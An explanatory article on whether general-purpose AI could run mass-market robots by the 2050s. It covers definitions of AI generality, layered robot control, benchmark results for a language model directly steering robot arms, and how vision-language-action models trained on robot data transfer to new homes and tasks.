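# Could a general-purpose AI be put in an off-the-shelf robot within the next few decades?

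## What would count as putting a general-purpose AI in an off-the-shelf robot?

A general-purpose AI is a system that can do a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody specifically built it for. An off-the-shelf robot is one that a household or firm can buy as a finished product, without a custom engineering project. Shops already sell robot vacuum cleaners, but their software does only one job. The question is whether, by about the 2050s, robots on ordinary sale will run on AI that can do almost any task. How likely this seems depends a good deal on what counts. A language model that steers a shop-bought robot arm over the internet would count under a loose definition, but a stricter one would require a machine that can run a household by itself.

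### General, narrow and human-level AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) contrasts general-purpose AI with narrow AI, which it defines as a system for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. Its standard example of general-purpose AI is a language model like those behind ChatGPT, but it also lists several models that control robots, including Google's Gemini Robotics and Nvidia's GR00T N1. It even includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt it to a variety of tasks. By this broad standard, robots with general-purpose AI already exist. Yet the report, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, also says that general-purpose systems cannot yet do basic physical tasks such as housework through a robot. These two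 findings are consistent because the label describes the range of tasks a model can attempt, regardless of how well it does them.

Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" scale rates performance and generality separately. It grades performance in steps from "emerging" through "competent" (level with the median skilled adult) to "superhuman", and classes each system as narrow or general. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, rates near the top for performance but is still narrow. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object that generality is a matter of degree and that two categories are too few. Their own scale has six levels. Systems at the lowest level can do nothing. Those at the second, including AlphaGo, have mastered a single task but can't transfer that ability even to closely related ones. The next levels are mastery of a family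 of related tasks, of several different domains (where they place ChatGPT-3.5), of most human cognitive domains, and of all of them. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the DeepMind scale sets a minimum performance across tasks, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel look at the number and diversity of tasks a system has mastered.

Robots in the middle of the scale are hard to classify. Figure, an American company that makes humanoid robots, reports in *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* that the model which had folded towels and sorted packages learned to load dishes from new data, with no new algorithms. That model is general if adaptability is enough. But a robot that needs new data for each chore is still less general than one that can do chores for which nobody collected data, and an owner would soon notice the difference. A long list of chores is therefore weaker evidence of generality than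 transfer, meaning success with objects, rooms or tasks that were not in the training data.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a stronger notion, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems usable in "essentially any phase of operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001 as the title for a book by Ben Goertzel. Definitions have multiplied since, and surveys of forecasters do not all use the same one.

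Most of these definitions use the word "cognitive". The "general" systems on the DeepMind scale need only handle non-physical tasks, so a system could reach the top of the scale and still be unable to pick up a mug. Burnell and colleagues' framework is less clear-cut. It divides intelligence into ten faculties and compares a system on each with a sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. One faculty, "generation", covers the production of speech, text and motor movements, so a strict application would have to test movement too. Burnell and colleagues leave response speed out of the ten because it depends partly on hardware and the network, though they want it measured as well. A delay that would be a nuisance in an office assistant may cause a robot to spill a full glass. The arrival of AGI, on most definitions, would therefore not by itself settle the question about robots.

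### Three readings of the question

On the connected reading, a general model runs in a data centre or on another outside computer, receives the robot's camera images over a network and sends commands back. The robot has to be one that anybody can buy, but its manufacturer need not have planned for the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have already done something like this in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, where GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship language model, chose the motion targets for robot arms, mostly in simulation and partly on real hardware.

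The on-board reading requires the general model to run on the robot's own computer, so that the robot keeps its abilities when the connection drops. The boundary with the connected reading is not perfectly sharp. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes Gemini Robotics as keeping its backbone (the large pretrained model that handles images and language) in the cloud, while only a smaller component that produces the movements runs on the robot. It seems right to count this as connected, because the general part of the system stays in the data centre.

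In the strong reading, which is probably the one most people picture, a system with roughly human-level abilities runs a mass-market robot that does most household or workplace tasks unaided. It doesn't matter where the computing happens. "Unaided" rules out teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot from a distance, and also remote workers who step in when the robot gets stuck, for example on a jammed drawer. Broad ability doesn't guarantee this independence, since a robot could attempt every chore in the house and still need a person on call for half of them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the DeepMind scale grades autonomy separately from performance and generality.

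In all three readings, "a general-purpose AI" sounds like one thing, but inside a robot it is usually several networks and some ordinary software. This need not disqualify it. Burnell and colleagues argue for testing a system as a whole, including its built-in modules, and point out that the human brain has modules too. They admit that the credit a model receives then depends on what engineers have built around it. A robot with a versatile language model and only a dozen fixed skills, for example, will look general until someone gives it a task that needs another skill. To see which parts of a robot make it general, one has to look at how its software is arranged.

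### From a request to a movement

Many current robots divide control into layers because their tasks run at very different speeds. A two-legged robot has to correct its balance hundreds of times a second or more to stay upright, but it can safely take a second or longer to work out what a person meant by a sentence.

Figure's humanoid software is a clear example. *Introducing Helix 02* describes its three layers. The bottom layer is a small network of 10 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second and handles balance and contact. The middle layer turns camera images, touch and joint positions into target positions for the whole body 200 times a second. The top layer interprets the scene and the spoken request, and sets goals much less often.

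The middle layer is software that turns what the robot senses into movement commands, which roboticists call a policy. A policy is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, if it takes images and an instruction as input, outputs movements, and was built from a pretrained vision-language model. Kadam and Parsa write the general form as a probability distribution, π(A | o), where o is the robot's current camera images, instruction and joint state, and A is a sequence of upcoming actions, a₁, a₂ and so on up to a fixed number. Engineers call this sequence a chunk. Producing movement in chunks reduces the build-up of small errors and allows more time to compute the next actions. GR00T N1, for instance, needs about 64 milliseconds on a data-centre processor to compute 16 actions. At 120 actions a second, those 16 last about 133 milliseconds, so the next chunk can be ready before the current one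 runs out. If a policy computes more slowly than the robot moves, the robot will stand still between chunks unless engineers find a workaround.

When a system adds a separate planner above the policy, the formula splits in two. The planner picks an intermediate goal z from p(z | images so far, instruction), and the policy then picks the actions from p(A | current images, joints, z). In some systems z is a short phrase such as "open the dishwasher", in others it is a path drawn on the camera image, and in Figure's it is a string of numbers that doesn't translate directly into words. Only the planner receives the instruction in this scheme, so the policy can't recover anything from the owner's words that the planner leaves out of z.

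Suppose someone tells a humanoid with Figure's three layers to put the mugs in the dishwasher. The planner has to pick out the mugs from the glasses and bowls, detect that the dishwasher door is shut, and set a sequence of goals: walk over and open the door, fetch the nearest mug, place it upside down in the upper rack, and go back for the next. It doesn't plan footsteps or finger positions.

Given the goal "fetch the nearest mug", the policy produces new joint targets every five milliseconds. Much of the chore's difficulty is in these movements. The robot has to separate stacked dishes, may have to pass a mug from one hand to the other to put it in the right way up, and has to place things in the rack to within a centimetre or so. Once the fingers close, they hide the mug from the camera in the robot's head, so the policy has to rely on cameras in the palms and pressure sensors in the fingertips.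 Meanwhile, the bottom layer adjusts the legs and waist every millisecond, because lifting a mug or stretching an arm out over an open door shifts the robot's balance.

The layers also handle different surprises. If the mug slips a little, the policy can tighten the grip before the planner responds. If the dishwasher turns out to be full of clean plates, adjusting the grip won't help, and only the planner can change the goal. Figure has published a video of its robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in four minutes without human help, and counts 61 separate actions in it. At the stated rates, the run also involved about 48,000 sets of joint targets and 240,000 cycles of the bottom layer. This is the company's own account of a demonstration it chose to show, so it is more useful as an illustration of how the layers work together than as evidence of the robot's reliability.

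A general model can operate at more than one level of this stack. Under hybrid control, it supervises or corrects a learned policy or controller, which still produces most of the movement. Under direct control, it sets the movement targets itself, as GPT-6 Astra did for Zhang and colleagues, and conventional software works out how the joints should reach them. Either arrangement could satisfy any of the three readings. Under hybrid control, however, the underlying policy or controller limits what the robot can physically do, however broad the general model's knowledge is.

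### Five conditions for the strong reading

The strong reading comes true only if all of the following hold at once. The connected and on-board readings ask for less.

1. A general model must be able to control a body. Every reading needs this, but the level differs. Useful work on a fair range of tasks is enough for the connected and on-board readings. The strong reading demands most ordinary chores, in buildings the model has never encountered, with nobody standing by.

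2. The model needs somewhere to run, with low enough latency, which is the delay between what the robot senses and the command that answers it. The on-board reading stands or falls with this condition, since the computer has to fit inside the robot and live off its battery. The connected reading needs only a data centre and a tolerable network. Because the strong reading can accept either arrangement, a failure to shrink the models would not sink it.

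3. The body must be adequate. This matters mainly to the strong reading, as a cheap arm bolted to a table is enough to show that a model can steer a robot. Ayonga Hereid, a roboticist at Ohio State University, sets out the physical difficulties in Ohio State News' *Why household robot servants are so hard to build*: hands with flexible fingers are expensive and hard to make, arms lose accuracy on a moving base, and homes have stairs and high shelves. His article is old enough to treat a Dyson announcement of May 2022 as news, so it is a better guide to what a body has to do than to what bodies can do now.

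4. Somebody must be able to sell the result at a price, reliability and level of safety that buyers and regulators accept. The strong reading needs this in full. For the other two it is enough that the robot itself is on sale, because a laboratory or a hobbyist may be content with a model that drops things.

5. The manufacturer must prefer generality. A company could have a capable general model to hand and still ship a narrow one, if the narrow one did the profitable jobs more cheaply. Hereid recommends special-purpose machines, such as kitchen robots, for a technical reason: household tasks are too complex for today's robots, and general-purpose home robots are "still a long way off". Whether manufacturers would go on building such machines once a general model could do the chores is a commercial matter, which his argument leaves open. The strong reading cannot do without a willing manufacturer.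 The on-board reading needs one in part, since the manufacturer usually decides what computer goes inside, and the connected reading hardly at all, provided the robot accepts commands from outside.

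## Can a general-purpose model already control a robot?

Roboticists first used language models as planners. In SayCan, which Ahn and colleagues presented in 2022, a language model picked the next step from a fixed list of skills, and a separate learned policy carried out each one. In 2026 several teams stopped using a fixed list and had a general model choose the robot's movements itself.

### How direct control works

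Zhang and colleagues ran their main test on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, and every attempt followed the same loop.

1. The model receives an instruction and a "recipe", a short text that describes the task and the stages that earn points. The recipe contains no sequence of actions.
2. At each turn the model gets three colour images, one from the robot's head and one from each wrist. It also gets the position, tilt and opening of both grippers and the angles of the joints. It gets no depth measurements, so it has to estimate distances from the pictures.
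3. The model answers with a target: where a gripper should go, how it should tilt and how far it should open. It can move one arm or both, or it can give up.
4. Conventional software, with nothing learned in it, checks whether the arm can reach the target and plans a path for the joints. If the target is out of reach, the arm stays still and the model gets an error message.
5. After the movement, the model receives new images and a note of how far the gripper ended up from its target. Then it chooses again, up to 100 times.

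Zhang and colleagues left out ready-made commands such as "pick" or "place" because these would have solved part of the task for the model. The path planner does not guarantee a safe movement, so if the model sends the gripper through a stack of blocks, the arm will knock the stack over.

### GPT-6 Astra against policies trained on robot data

GPT-6 Astra made 2,100 attempts, 50 at each task, and succeeded in 22.48% of them. It beat all 40 policies on RoboDojo's public leaderboard, where the best, DM0.5, reached 19.34%. Those policies learned from robot data (the next section explains how), but nobody had fine-tuned Astra to control a robot for the test.

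Two other language models did very badly in the same loop, so the surrounding software can't explain Astra's result. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% of its attempts, and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.92% of a smaller set of 420. Zhang and colleagues also summarise *Claude Plays Robotics* (Berman and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026), which tested models on LIBERO, another simulated benchmark. Successive frontier models got further through the tasks, but none completed more than 5.5% of them.

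By October, *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) had reported a score of 83.5% for Astra on 40 tasks from LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered lighting, camera angles and layouts. This score isn't directly comparable with the 5.5% from three months earlier, because Zhou and colleagues put demonstrations in the prompt and used a different interface. However, the RoboDojo figures for GPT-5.5 and Astra come from identical conditions, and they differ by a factor of 25.

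The comparison with the robot policies is less controlled. The policies did not get the recipes, and Zhang and colleagues took the policies' scores from the leaderboard instead of rerunning them. The recipes alone can't explain Astra's result, since GPT-5.5 had them too, but nobody has measured how much they helped Astra. OpenAI has not opened Astra's training data to outsiders, so they can't check whether it included material about the benchmark. The lead of three percentage points also comes from a single run of the evaluation in one simulator, and it might not hold in another.

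### Understanding the task and failing at it

Success rates vary widely between tasks. In push_T, where the robot slides a T-shaped block into position, Astra succeeded in 60% of attempts and the best public policy in 0.7%. Astra also solved 40% of the tasks in which the robot has to complete an equation, while the best policy solved none. But on make_kong, a mahjong move, Astra succeeded in 0% of attempts and the best policy in 90%. Astra also did worse at building a tower (2% against 78.7%) and inserting tubes into a rack (0% against 59.3%).

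The results across RoboDojo's five task groups show much the same pattern. Astra reached 31% on open-ended instructions, compared with about 2% for DM0.5. DM0.5 did better on precision tasks, with nearly 17% to Astra's 4%, and was also ahead on long sequences and on tasks that depend on memory.

Astra failed the mahjong task because it couldn't move the tile properly, although it could choose the correct one. According to *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026), the robot has to flip the tile and add it to a row, but one arm can't turn the tile far enough and still place it. The robot therefore has to pass the tile from one arm to the other, and Astra never tried this in the runs without a demonstration. When the prompt included a demonstration, Astra copied the handover, but it knocked the row over with its last push and still scored zero.

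Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap across 164 tasks from five benchmarks. Astra succeeded in 73% of attempts at tasks that depend on understanding an instruction or a rule, but in only 36% of attempts at tasks that need precision. The two groups overlap and differ in difficulty, so these figures don't measure the two abilities separately. To check this more directly, Zhou and colleagues built 36 scenes with simple goals and awkward geometry, such as passing a long bar through a narrow opening or standing a book upright in a slot. Without demonstrations, Astra succeeded in four of the 36 (11.1%).

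Some of the failures come from poor anticipation. In one LIBERO-Plus task, the robot had to open the top drawer of a cabinet and put a bowl inside. Astra opened the drawer first, as the instruction suggested, but the open drawer then made it impossible to reach the bowl. A household robot would often face this kind of problem.

Astra is better at correcting mistakes that it can see. Zhang and colleagues took eight scenes in which it could pick up the requested object and altered the set-up. It succeeded in all eight when every image was upside down, in four when they reversed the signs of the coordinates, and in three when they shifted every movement at random by about 10 centimetres. In one run with reversed signs, it detected from the wrist camera that it had forwards and backwards the wrong way round, and it changed course. The changed limits in the tool's description may have helped.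 The sample is tiny, but this ability would be useful on the connected reading, where the robot's body may be unfamiliar to the model.

### How much depends on the software around the model

The early results may understate what the model can do. Wang and colleagues suspected that much of Astra's apparent clumsiness came from its harness, the software that passes observations to the model and turns its answers into movements. They started with Zhang and colleagues' harness and changed it one step at a time, testing each version in 111 attempts across all 42 RoboDojo tasks. They mainly used the benchmark's score, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit, to compare versions.

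The original harness scored 29.7. It kept only the two latest sets of images, so the model lost sight of anything that an arm had since covered. A new session program that kept the whole visual history raised the score to 34.7. Wang and colleagues then stopped every movement after about 0.8 seconds so that the model could look again. Previously, when the path planner occasionally produced a wild swing of the arm, the whole swing ran before the model received new images. The change raised the score to 38.0, with most of the gain on precision tasks.

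Better information about the scene helped more. Readings of grip force and finger position let the model tell whether it was holding something. A separate program then estimated depth from the ordinary camera images. Its distances were wrong by tens of centimetres, but it mostly ranked objects correctly from nearest to farthest, and this seems to have been enough to improve the model's grasping. Over 42 attempts, the gripper closed on nothing 16 times instead of 41. Finally, the model was allowed to write short programs to calculate coordinates, and the limit of 100 decisions was removed. The score reached 50.3, and the success rate was 43.3%, about twice the 22.5% of the original harness in its full evaluation.

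None of these changes added a learned policy, so this is still direct control. Some of the gain may be luck, because Wang and colleagues chose which changes to keep by their effect on the same 111 attempts. Even so, performance doubled within weeks with the same model, so it would be unwise to treat 22% as an upper limit.

The failures that remained in the best version are harder to fix. Most were specific to one task, such as a plan that did not suit the arm, an accidental knock or a slipping grasp. Wang and colleagues think that removing them would take trial and error on each task. If they are right, better harnesses will bring a general model only part of the way to the strong reading, because nobody can practise every chore in every house.

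### Direct control against hybrid control

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) compares direct and hybrid control for the robot maker Galbot. In the hybrid version for the RoboDojo tasks, a vision-language-action model (VLA) called π0.5 proposes the next 50 steps of movement. Astra reviews the proposal and either lets the first few steps run or substitutes a short correction.

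The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. The last two rows come from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen in which the robot's arm sits on a moving base.

| Simulated test | π0.5 alone | Direct | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten two-armed RoboDojo tasks | 15.7% | 26% | 48% |
| Ten simple single-arm tasks (RoboLab) | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| Kitchen tasks in π0.5's training | 32% | 22% | 40% |
| New combinations of kitchen tasks | 4% | 56% | 36% |

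On the RoboDojo tasks, hybrid control nearly doubled the success rate. Astra supplied only 14% of the movement steps and π0.5 the rest, so a few well-placed corrections apparently made a large difference. The gains were largest in tasks that involved a lot of contact or many stages. On the benchmark's partial-credit measure, the score for building a tower rose from 12 to 64, and the score for folding clothes rose from 40 to 100. Direct control was still better at sorting objects into categories, where it scored 100 and the hybrid scored 71.

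The version of π0.5 in this test had been trained on the RoboDojo tasks. On RoboLab, which offers no training data for its tasks, the policy's guidance was poor, and Astra did slightly better without it. Similarly, in the kitchen tests, policy assistance improved Astra's results on tasks from the policy's training and worsened them on combinations that were not in that training.

Hybrid control therefore looks like the better choice for a known list of chores. For unexpected chores, which are the better test of generality, the learned policy may hinder as much as it helps. The evidence is thin, however. Each kitchen figure in the last row comes from only 25 attempts, and the two versions also differed in how they managed the model's memory. Over all 75 kitchen attempts, the hybrid's lead (29 successes to 25) could easily be due to chance. The RoboDojo figure for π0.5 alone is a recalculation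 from published results, and the Galbot Team picked mostly tasks on which π0.5 had done badly, which left more room for improvement.

### Fingers and legs

Most of these tests use grippers with two jaws. Hands with several fingers are much harder for Astra. In a set of ten tasks with simulated hands, direct control averaged 16.6 points out of 100, compared with 44.2 for π0.5 alone. The hybrid scored 61.6, with Astra supplying about 12% of the steps. Zhou and colleagues also found that Astra did poorly on a benchmark with a humanoid's hands. It succeeded in only 19% of attempts, even with demonstrations in the prompt, while the best trained policy had a reported success rate of 60.5%.

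Astra did worst at turning an object within the hand. A controller trained for this task kept a cylinder close to the desired angle 77% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Astra. Neither controller dropped a rectangular block in five runs, but Astra turned it far too slowly. To keep an object turning, some fingers have to let go and find a new hold while the others support the weight, but Astra mostly just held on.

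Astra did no better at walking. The Galbot Team asked it to guide a simulated humanoid through an obstacle course by specifying the motion of the whole body. Astra had to supply 1,625 mutually consistent numbers for each half-second of movement, and a learned controller then tried to make the body follow them. Astra had five attempts, with notes from the earlier ones. The humanoid fell on the first, got almost nowhere on the next three, and on the fifth stayed upright for 30 seconds but stopped 6.5 metres short of the goal. A planner built for walking reached the goal in 13 seconds.

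The results are different when Astra only has to decide where to go. Using a single forward-facing camera, it followed 46 of 50 English route descriptions to the end. In one set of buildings, it found the requested kind of object in 41 of 50 searches, though often after long detours. When Astra directed a pretrained controller that managed a humanoid's balance and limbs, the two together completed 50 of 60 tasks that involved bending, picking things up, carrying them or passing them from hand to hand. How well a model directly controls an arm is therefore a poor guide to how well it would directly control a whole body. A general model still seems to need a learned controller beneath it to move legs and fingers.

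### Time and tokens

In the last walking attempt, Astra needed 250 calls to produce 30 seconds of movement, or about 0.12 seconds per call. Each call took 39.86 seconds on average, so the whole attempt took about two and three-quarter hours of computation, some 330 times as long as the movement itself. The purpose-built planner needed about 0.08 seconds per plan.

The run was possible only because the simulator paused the physics while Astra computed. A real robot that waited 40 seconds in mid-step would fall. An arm on a table can usually wait, which is one reason the manipulation results are so much better. Even then, the delays are long. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, an attempt took an average of 7.8 minutes on LIBERO-Plus, about nine times as long as a family of VLAs needed, and 28.4 minutes on RoboDojo, more than ten times as long, although the test settings were not identical.

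Astra also uses many tokens, the small pieces of text and image data that a language model processes and its provider charges for. On the ten RoboDojo tasks, direct control used 1.13 billion tokens for 50 attempts, or about 23 million each. Most were repeats, because the model receives the history of the attempt again at every turn. Wang and colleagues put the cost of their best version at no less than $12.53 per attempt. This paid for at most about 20 seconds of arm movement, because the benchmark limits each attempt to 500 control steps.

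Hybrid control cut token use on RoboDojo by only 45%, to about 12.5 million per attempt, even though π0.5 supplied 86% of the movement, because Astra still had to look at the proposals before they ran. In the kitchen tests, hybrid control sent more requests to the general-purpose model than direct control did, 8,941 against 7,910.

Another way to avoid the delay is to have the model write a program in advance. Zhang and colleagues asked Astra to program two simulated robot hands to play the piano. The finished program sent new commands to the joints every 0.05 seconds without calling the model. After 33 tries in simulation, it played a two-handed "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" with an accuracy of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, about level with a controller trained by reinforcement learning (0.89). Another program reached only 0.60 on an excerpt from a Chopin nocturne after 150 tries. The "Twinkle"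 program also played a C major scale well but a D major scale badly. The method allows fast movement, but each program may work for only a narrow range of tasks, and this kind of practice needs a simulator or a robot that can withstand dozens of failed attempts.

### Tests on real robots

Nearly all the figures so far come from simulation. Zhang and colleagues also began the official hardware version of RoboDojo, but they stopped because Astra repeatedly commanded unreasonable or unsafe movements. Some of these damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. They kept records of 33 attempts at 12 tasks with three models of arm. One attempt, at stacking bowls, succeeded completely. These records are a selected sample from an abandoned test, so 3% is not a fair estimate of Astra's success rate on hardware. The damage is still informative, because researchers can reset a simulator after a collision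 without having broken any equipment.

Zhou and colleagues got further with a two-armed robot on a wheeled base, made by the company Rokae. They tested Astra on five tasks, with five attempts at each. Astra put a block in a bowl every time. It succeeded in two out of five attempts at each of two tasks, fitting a block into a tight cup and pouring the contents of a cup into a drawer. It swapped the fruit and vegetables on a shelf in one out of five. It never grasped a mango that lay beside a peach, because the mango was too long for the gripper and Astra had to approach it from an unusual angle. Overall, it succeeded in 10 out of 25 attempts. Some attempts lasted about 20 minutes, and in one of them the robot knocked over the shelf.

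These tests probably come closest to the connected reading. They show that a general model can already do simple jobs with a real arm, but it is still well short of doing useful work on a fair range of tasks. Someone would have to watch it for 20 minutes while it rearranged groceries, and it might knock over the shelf.

With one demonstration of a similar task in the prompt, the total doubled to 20 out of 25, and Astra grasped the mango in three attempts out of five. Results are mixed on whether demonstrations help in general. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated tests, success over 340 matched attempts fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the demonstration consisted of images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when it was a description in words. Wang and colleagues found no clear effect on the score. In another of Zhou and colleagues' simulated tests, a sequence of video frames alone made no difference,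 but adding the recorded movements and a written explanation raised success from 64% to 86%.

The format and the tasks may both be part of the explanation. A demonstration can show that a mango needs a sideways grip, but it helps little if the robot already has the right plan and lacks the precision to carry it out. If the hardware result holds up in larger tests, an owner could partly make up for a general model's clumsiness by showing it each new job once.

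## How far do models trained on robot data carry over to new homes and tasks?

The learned policies in those tests were better than GPT-6 Astra at precise work, but they had learned it from recordings of robots doing the same or similar tasks. An off-the-shelf robot will arrive in a home where nobody has recorded any training data, so its usefulness depends on how well its training carries over. Training carries over to a new room much more easily than to a new task.

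### How a VLA produces movement

A VLA has two main parts. The backbone converts the camera images and the instruction into features, long lists of numbers that represent the scene and the request. A smaller network, the action head, combines these features with the robot's joint positions and produces a chunk of movement. In π0.7, a model from the US company Physical Intelligence, the backbone has about 4 billion parameters and the action head has 860 million. Each chunk has 50 steps, which is one second of movement on most of the company's robots (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps before it switches to a newer chunk.

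VLAs learn mostly by imitating recordings of teleoperated robots. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded movements more probable, given the images and the instruction. Predicting the average recorded movement would cause errors when operators do a task in different ways. If half of them reach around a vase on the left and half on the right, the average path goes through the vase. Many recent VLAs avoid this averaging by using flow matching, in which the action head learns to turn random noise into one plausible movement.

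Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, set out the method as follows. Let A be a recorded chunk and ε a chunk of the same size filled with random numbers. Training picks a number τ between 0 and 1 and blends the two:

A^τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA

The blend is pure noise at τ = 0 and the full demonstration at τ = 1. The action head receives the blend, τ, the backbone's features and the joint positions, and predicts the direction from the noise ε to the demonstration A, which is A − ε. Training reduces the squared error, ‖v − (A − ε)‖², where v is the head's prediction.

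For example, one number in the chunk might be the position of one joint at one moment, on a scale where most recorded values lie between −1 and 1. If the demonstration has 0.8 and the random number is −0.4, the correct direction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. With τ at 0.25, the blend is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1. The head receives −0.1 and should output 1.2.

When the robot is working, it has no demonstration, so the head starts from noise and follows its own predictions. ScaleVLA does this in four steps, each adding a quarter of the predicted direction. A perfect head would move from −0.4 to −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and then 0.8. In practice, the predicted direction changes between steps because several demonstrations may fit the same images. Depending on the starting noise, the robot may pass to the left or right of the vase, but it should rarely hit it.

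The backbone's knowledge of objects and language comes from the web, and training on movement can damage that knowledge. Kadam and Parsa describe a common remedy, which is to block the action head's error signals from reaching the backbone. π0.7 also does this. Without some protection like this, a robot might learn to grasp well but lose part of the general knowledge that would help it in an unfamiliar kitchen.

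### New homes

Physical Intelligence's earlier model, π0.5, gave the first detailed evidence on new homes. The company recorded about 400 hours of wheeled, two-armed robots doing housework in about 100 homes (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0.5*, 2025). In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as arms fixed to tables, laboratory robots and captioned images from the web. π0.5 also chooses each subtask itself before it produces the movements.

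The most realistic test took place in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten attempts at each task. Many of these tasks took two to five minutes. Black and colleagues report consistent success, but their measure gives partial credit, so a robot that moves half the dishes scores about 50%.

They also ran a more controlled experiment in mock kitchens and bedrooms to find out how much the variety of homes matters. They trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, giving each version the same number of distinct examples. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a control trained on data from the test rooms.

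The robot did these chores almost as well in unfamiliar rooms as in familiar ones. But the training data contained plenty of similar cleaning and tidying, so the experiment provides little evidence about unfamiliar chores. Training on a variety of homes was not enough by itself, since a version that learned only from the mobile robots in the 104 locations did significantly worse. So did a version that learned only from the test rooms. Data from other kinds of robot made a large difference. Web data had no clear effect on the chores, though it helped the robot pick out kinds of object that were missing from the robot data.

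The remaining mistakes were often mundane. The robot couldn't open drawers with unfamiliar handles, its arm blocked its view of a spill it was supposed to wipe, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away. Black and colleagues also tried having GPT-4 choose the subtasks instead of π0.5, and this version performed worst of all those they compared. GPT-4 was already old by then, so the result is a poor guide to what a general planner can do in 2026.

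### New tasks and new bodies

π0.7 appeared a year later, in April 2026, and Ai and colleagues tested it on harder kinds of transfer. Its training data included failures, clumsy demonstrations and attempts by the company's earlier models. Recordings like these normally make a policy worse because it imitates the mistakes. Physical Intelligence therefore labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, and put the labels in the prompt. When the robot is at work, the prompt asks for top quality and no mistakes. In an experiment on folding T-shirts and shorts, adding lower-quality recordings kept improving the version with labels but could harm the version without them.

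The prompt can also include a picture of the goal. A separate image model, itself trained on web data, draws what the robot's cameras should show a few seconds later. These pictures mattered most when an instruction went against patterns in the robot's training data. That data included many examples of moving food from the fridge to the microwave but none of the reverse, and the pictures were critical to success when someone asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge.

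One experiment tested whether π0.7 could fold shirts with a type of robot that was missing from the company's laundry data. Most of that data came from light, two-armed robots, and none came from the UR5e arms used in the test, which are much heavier industrial arms. The model succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced teleoperators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded in 80.6%. The model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms, whereas operators of the light robots had often tilted the gripper. The human figure is for first attempts, and people would presumably improve with practice. Even so, this kind of transfer would matter commercially, because a manufacturer could reuse old data when it changed its hardware.

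Short new tasks, such as wiping a pair of headphones or scooping rice into a cooker, often worked without any preparation, but longer ones did not. When told only to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, π0.7 could not complete several minutes of unfamiliar steps, but it succeeded when a person gave it spoken instructions along the way, such as "open the air fryer". After the researchers used these instructions to train the part of the system that chooses subtasks, the robot did about as well alone as it had with coaching, and nobody had to operate its arms to teach it. An owner might accept coaching a robot for a few favourite recipes, but needing to do so falls short of the strong reading.

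Ai and colleagues give typical success rates above 90% for tasks in the training data and 60–80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. A robot with an independent 80% chance of success at each of five unfamiliar jobs would finish all five about one time in three. At 60%, it would finish all five about one time in 13. The new tasks given to π0.7 may also not be entirely new to it. Nobody had deliberately recorded them, but the training data is so large that it may include related skills, and similar appliances did appear in videos of people and in outside datasets.

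A much larger test gave far lower figures. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares LingBot-VLA, a VLA trained by the Chinese company Robbyant, with three others, including π0.5. The test covered 100 tabletop tasks and 22,500 attempts on real robots. Each model was first trained on 130 demonstrations of each task, so the tasks weren't new to the models. On average, LingBot-VLA succeeded in 16.87% of attempts and π0.5 in 13.00%. With partial credit, they scored about 35% and 27%.

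Robbyant tuned and tested its competitors' models itself, so the ranking deserves some suspicion, but the company had no reason to understate its own result. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the gap between these figures and Physical Intelligence's. The benchmark was designed for diversity, and about half of the elementary actions in its tasks were not among the 100 most common in LingBot-VLA's training data. Physical Intelligence chose its own tasks and used robots it knew well. π0.7 was not tested and might have done better. Still, the results suggest that success on a dozen well-chosen chores is a weak predictor of success on a hundred others.

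### Google's and Figure's systems

Kadam and Parsa report that Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 also transfers skills among two different two-armed robots and a humanoid called Apollo, and that it alternates written reasoning with movement. Google calls the transfer method "Motion Transfer" but has not described its design, so other laboratories can't easily check which part of the training produces the effect.

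*A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports results for Helix 2.5, which Figure announced in October. The results come only from Figure. The company trained earlier versions of Helix on data from the places where the robots would work, so their dishwashing and tidying are weaker evidence of transfer. It tested Helix 2.5 on its humanoid in 30 unfamiliar homes around San Francisco, where it had recorded no training data. The robot tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels, and it finished the whole task in 56% of attempts. An otherwise identical system without the new pretraining on recordings of human activity did so in 8%.

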